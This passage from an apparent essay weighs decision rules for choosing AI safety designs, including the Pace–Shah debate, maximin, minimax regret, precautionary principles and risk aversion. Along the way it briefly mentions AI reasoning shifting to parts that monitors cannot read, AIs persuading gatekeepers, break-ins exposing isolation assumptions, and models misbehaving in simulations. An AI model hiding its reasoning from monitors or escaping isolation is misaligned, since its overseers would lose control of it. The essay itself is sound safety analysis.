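Ben Pace and Rohin Shah disagreed about the same issue in 2019. Shah, an alignment researcher, had argued that when people understand AI systems better, they are more likely to build ones that are useful and do what people want. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Pace agreed that this was true of most engineering. But he argued that if a system faces optimisers much more powerful than its builders, the builders must spend a lot of extra time making it secure, or other forces will take it over and it won't be useful for long.

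Pace's example is a prison where the inmates do maintenance work. The guards start watching office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. Inmates who meant to dig a tunnel in block 17 now dig it in block 18. The guards get more useful work but no more security. Pace worried that tools for reading an AI's reasoning could have the same effect, if harmful reasoning moves to the parts that people can't yet read. In the formula, such tools would make the system more valuable but leave q unchanged.

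Shah accepted that people would need security against a powerful adversary, but he wanted to avoid creating one. He listed several ways this might happen:

- People might agree not to build the most dangerous systems.
- Powerful systems might turn out not to have explicit goals.
- AI might make people more capable at the same pace as it improves.
- Developers might align a slightly better system, use it to help align the next one, and carry on like this.
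- Simple patches might be enough, though Shah didn't like this argument.

He also said that his whole comment assumed continuous progress, and that evidence of a sudden jump would radically change his beliefs. This is how people should treat their assumptions under the weakest version of the design rule.

Another participant replied that Yudkowsky wouldn't want safety to depend on adversaries being easy to avoid, and would want an approach that still worked if developers accidentally got vastly more optimisation than they intended. Shah agreed that this was desirable, all else being equal, but expected it to take a lot more time and effort. He wrote that it was "an empirical question" whether people had that time and effort to spare. He added that getting AGI sooner might reduce other risks to human survival, in which case the extra safety might not be worth the wait.

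Suppose those other risks come to 0.1% a year, AGI would end them, and the robust design takes ten years longer. The delay then adds about a 1% chance of catastrophe. With q at 50%, the robust design is better only if p is above about 2%. Many people who worry about AI would put p far higher than that, so for them the robust design is still better despite Shah's point. But they have to estimate p, at least as a range, to conclude this. They also have to consider what other developers will do during those ten years. If a competitor finishes a limit-dependent system first, the careful developer's extra work will have prevented very little.

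Shah made a related point about agreements not to build AGI. He thought such an agreement might be feasible if everything people knew suggested that AGI would probably kill them all, but quite infeasible if the evidence suggested that a design would work but might fail if the system somehow turned out much more powerful than expected. This is a problem for anyone who defends threshold claims only as design rules. A programmer may agree to hash a password just because disaster can't be ruled out, but governments and companies asked to give up something very valuable will want to know how likely the disaster is.

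Shah also hoped that AI systems would first fail in ways that weren't catastrophic, so that people would see which paths they had overlooked. If they do, developers can wait for a warning before adopting the robust design. With the earlier figures (C = 2, L = 1,000 and q = 0.5) and a 90% chance of a warning early enough for developers to switch, the break-even probability for adopting it now rises from 0.4% to about 4%. The break-ins of July 2026 were failures of roughly this kind, since they did limited harm and exposed mistaken assumptions about isolation. They don't show that a warning will come before every serious failure, or that developers will change their designs when one does.

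One participant wrote that the discussion had revealed a possible "deep crux". They had taken Yudkowsky's refusal to guess the speed of improvement as a helpful example, and now thought it might explain much of the disagreement between the two approaches.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

Defenders of the design rule can reply that they never meant to compare expected losses. They may say that when the stakes are high and nobody knows the odds, it is rational to consider only the worst possible outcome. The best-known rule of this kind is the one Niiniluoto called minimax, which philosophers more often call maximin because it maximises the minimum payoff.

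The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why hardly anyone accepts maximin as a general rule. One option is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another is worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If the first scenario has a 99% chance of occurring, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.90, so following maximin gives up nearly eight points on average to avoid a 1% chance of being one point worse off.

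The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in a special setting. He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, deprives them of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and circumstances. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, took Rawls's conditions for using the rule and in 2006 made them the basis of a "core precautionary principle". He recommends maximin when:

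1. nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or such knowledge is extremely insecure;
2. the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner who has no idea how likely a fire is still has reason to buy it, because the premium is small and losing the house without compensation would be ruinous. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which covers risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence that it threatens human existence. That argument supports some kind of intervention, but more is needed to show that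 a particular design is the right precaution.

### Do threshold claims meet the conditions?

Many threshold claims meet the condition that the odds be insecure. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree so widely about the chance of doom that outsiders can reasonably call the odds insecure. But the condition fails where people have a good track record of prediction or a theory, as cryptographers do for RSA.

Whether people care little about further gains depends on how much they give up by taking the precaution. A company that isolates its test computers properly gives up very little. A ten-year delay gives up much more if AI would have cured diseases or removed other dangers in that time. Some philosophers interpret the condition to mean that certain outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. That interpretation supports delay only if all the terrible outcomes come from going ahead, and Shah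 argued that some of them may come from delay.

The problem with the third condition is less obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an unacceptable outcome, but maximin also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a robust design that may fail can't do that. In the earlier example, the limit-dependent design loses 1,000 at worst, while the robust design loses 1,002, because it adds a loss of 2 and can still fail. Maximin therefore selects the limit-dependent design.

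The Internet Encyclopedia's article gives a case with the same structure, from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might do no good. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, which counts as a loss of 5, and the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12. If people add the chemical, the worst result is that the lake dies anyway, for a total loss of 17. If they do nothing, the worst result is a loss of 12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice.

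Another rule, minimax regret, gives the opposite answer in both cases. It defines regret as the gap between a result and the best that people could have achieved in the same circumstances, and selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Leaving the lake alone has a maximum regret of 7, the difference between losing the lake and using the chemical, while adding the chemical has a maximum of 5. In the AI example, the maximum is 998 for the limit-dependent design and 2 for the robust one.

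So designers who want to avoid probabilities can reach the defenders' conclusion by using minimax regret. But because that rule ignores how likely the robust design is to help, it would still favor the design if it had one chance in a billion of working. Anyone who finds that absurd has to consider q again. Designers who keep maximin need an option that guarantees safety, and the most plausible one is not building the system. Yudkowsky would probably give the same advice, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two designs, and it doesn't guarantee safety if somebody else builds the system.

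Gardiner's fourth condition raises the original objection to threshold claims again. An ability isn't realistic just because nobody can refute the claim that an AI could have it. Somebody has to give a reason to take the claim seriously, because otherwise a fanciful catastrophe would count as much as a likely one. The Internet Encyclopedia mentions a rule proposed by the philosopher Martin Peterson that removes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. It would remove both designs, and probably everything else the developers could do.

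Nobody thinks an omnipotent AI is realistic, so Gardiner's principle can't justify the Omni Test, and at most justifies designing for systems up to some bound. Within such a bound, some threats have more evidence behind them than others. Shor's method makes an attack on RSA realistic, and the role-playing games make it realistic that a clever AI would sometimes persuade a gatekeeper. There is much less evidence that some level of intelligence would defeat every well-built barrier.

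The requirement that outcomes be realistic is also in some tension with the claim that nobody knows the odds. Anyone who can separate realistic outcomes from fantasies must have some evidence about how likely they are, even if it supports only a rough range. The philosopher David Resnik avoids this problem by separating plausibility from probability. He would judge a threat's plausibility by whether it fits with what we know, resembles earlier cases and has a simple explanation, and would accept that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. Nobody would then have to estimate p, but a threat could pass the test even though hardly anyone would think it worth an expensive precaution.

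### Applying the same caution to the replacement

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. As Steel states them, the precaution must require very little sacrifice and be sure to prevent the catastrophe. Many decision rules that otherwise disagree would recommend the precaution in such a case, so the case doesn't show which rule to follow when precautions are burdensome or unreliable. Critics of precaution agree that people should prevent a catastrophe when doing so requires almost no sacrifice, but point out that real policies involve hard trade-offs. The password hash is a weak argument for the design rule for the same reason, since nearly everyone would use the hash, including people who would reject the rule in any harder case.

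Steel also describes a dilemma for the precautionary principle in general. A weak version, on which uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat, is true but trivial. A strong version, which demands precautions against every plausible and serious threat, often forbids the precautions themselves because they pose such threats too. A common answer is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies. Steel replies that the evidence that a precaution is harmful may also reach that minimum.

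Another answer is to consider only the danger that the precaution is meant to prevent. On this view, giving a patient antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a significant harm in this way. The same objection applies to a developer who considers how a sealed computer could fail but not how its replacement could.

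Steel's solution includes a consistency test: a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. The design rule, as people state it, often fails this test. If it forbids relying on a limit on the AI because the limit is doubtful, it must also forbid relying on the AI's good aims, since designers can't be confident of those either.

Steel would fix this by choosing a safety target, then adopting the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. For the design rule, designers might act on a doubt only if somebody can describe a credible way for the limit to fail and nobody can describe an equally credible way for the replacement to fail. The change from RSA to lattice-based cryptography meets this standard, since Shor's algorithm threatens RSA but not the new standards. Replacing a sealed computer with an AI that its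 developers believe to be friendly doesn't obviously meet it, given how several models behaved in AISI's simulations. Using both, which Yudkowsky already recommends, would avoid the comparison.

Steel's efficiency test then selects the least costly precaution among those that pass. This is close to what the commenter on Arbital wanted, but it doesn't determine how much cost people should accept for that precaution.

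### Pessimism that still uses numbers

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two ways to give bad outcomes special attention without ignoring probabilities. Under ambiguity aversion, people who can't assign a precise probability decide as though the probabilities were unfavourable. Under risk avoidance, people give more weight to worse outcomes whatever the probabilities are.

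Ambiguity aversion seems to suit threshold claims because nobody has a precise value for p, but its support for the design rule depends on being pessimistic about the limit without being equally pessimistic about the replacement. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and a cautious designer assumes 10%. With L at 1,000, the limit-dependent design has an expected loss of 100. The robust design costs 2, and if q is 50% its total expected loss is 52, so the designer should choose it. But if q could be anywhere from 50% to 99%, a consistently cautious designer assumes 99%. The robust design then has an expected loss of 101, which makes the limit-dependent design slightly better.

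There may be good reasons to treat the two differently. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin, who argue for precaution when people understand the consequences of one option well and the other depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". Their argument rests on a claim about the world, that most surprises are unpleasant. If that is true, an analysis of the known risks makes the second option look better than it is. This favours hashes over a fortress, since experts have studied hash functions for decades and nobody has studied that particular fortress. For advanced AI it may favour the sealed computer, since engineers understand cables and locked rooms far better than they understand what training does to a network's aims.

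The philosopher Lara Buchak describes risk avoidance more precisely. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she gives the example of someone choosing between music school and law school. This person has a 10% chance of succeeding as a musician, which they value at 10, and a 99% chance of succeeding as a lawyer, which they value at 1. Failure in either is worth nothing. Music has a slightly higher average value, 1 against 0.99. But a risk-avoidant person might square the probability of success before multiplying, which makes music worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, and law about 0.98. Buchak considers both ways of weighing the options reasonable.

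Applying the same squaring to the choice of AI design lowers the break-even probability. With C at 2, L at 1,000 and q at 0.5, it falls from 0.4% to about 0.2%, and with q at 0.99, from 20% to about 11%. A more risk-averse designer would get lower figures still. This caution makes the robust design easier to justify, but the designer still has to estimate p and q, and a poor robust design still needs a much higher p than a good one.

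Buchak also argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to climate policy, which affects future generations. AI developers choose for billions of people without asking them, so they have a similar reason to accept higher costs for safety than they would if they risked only their own money.
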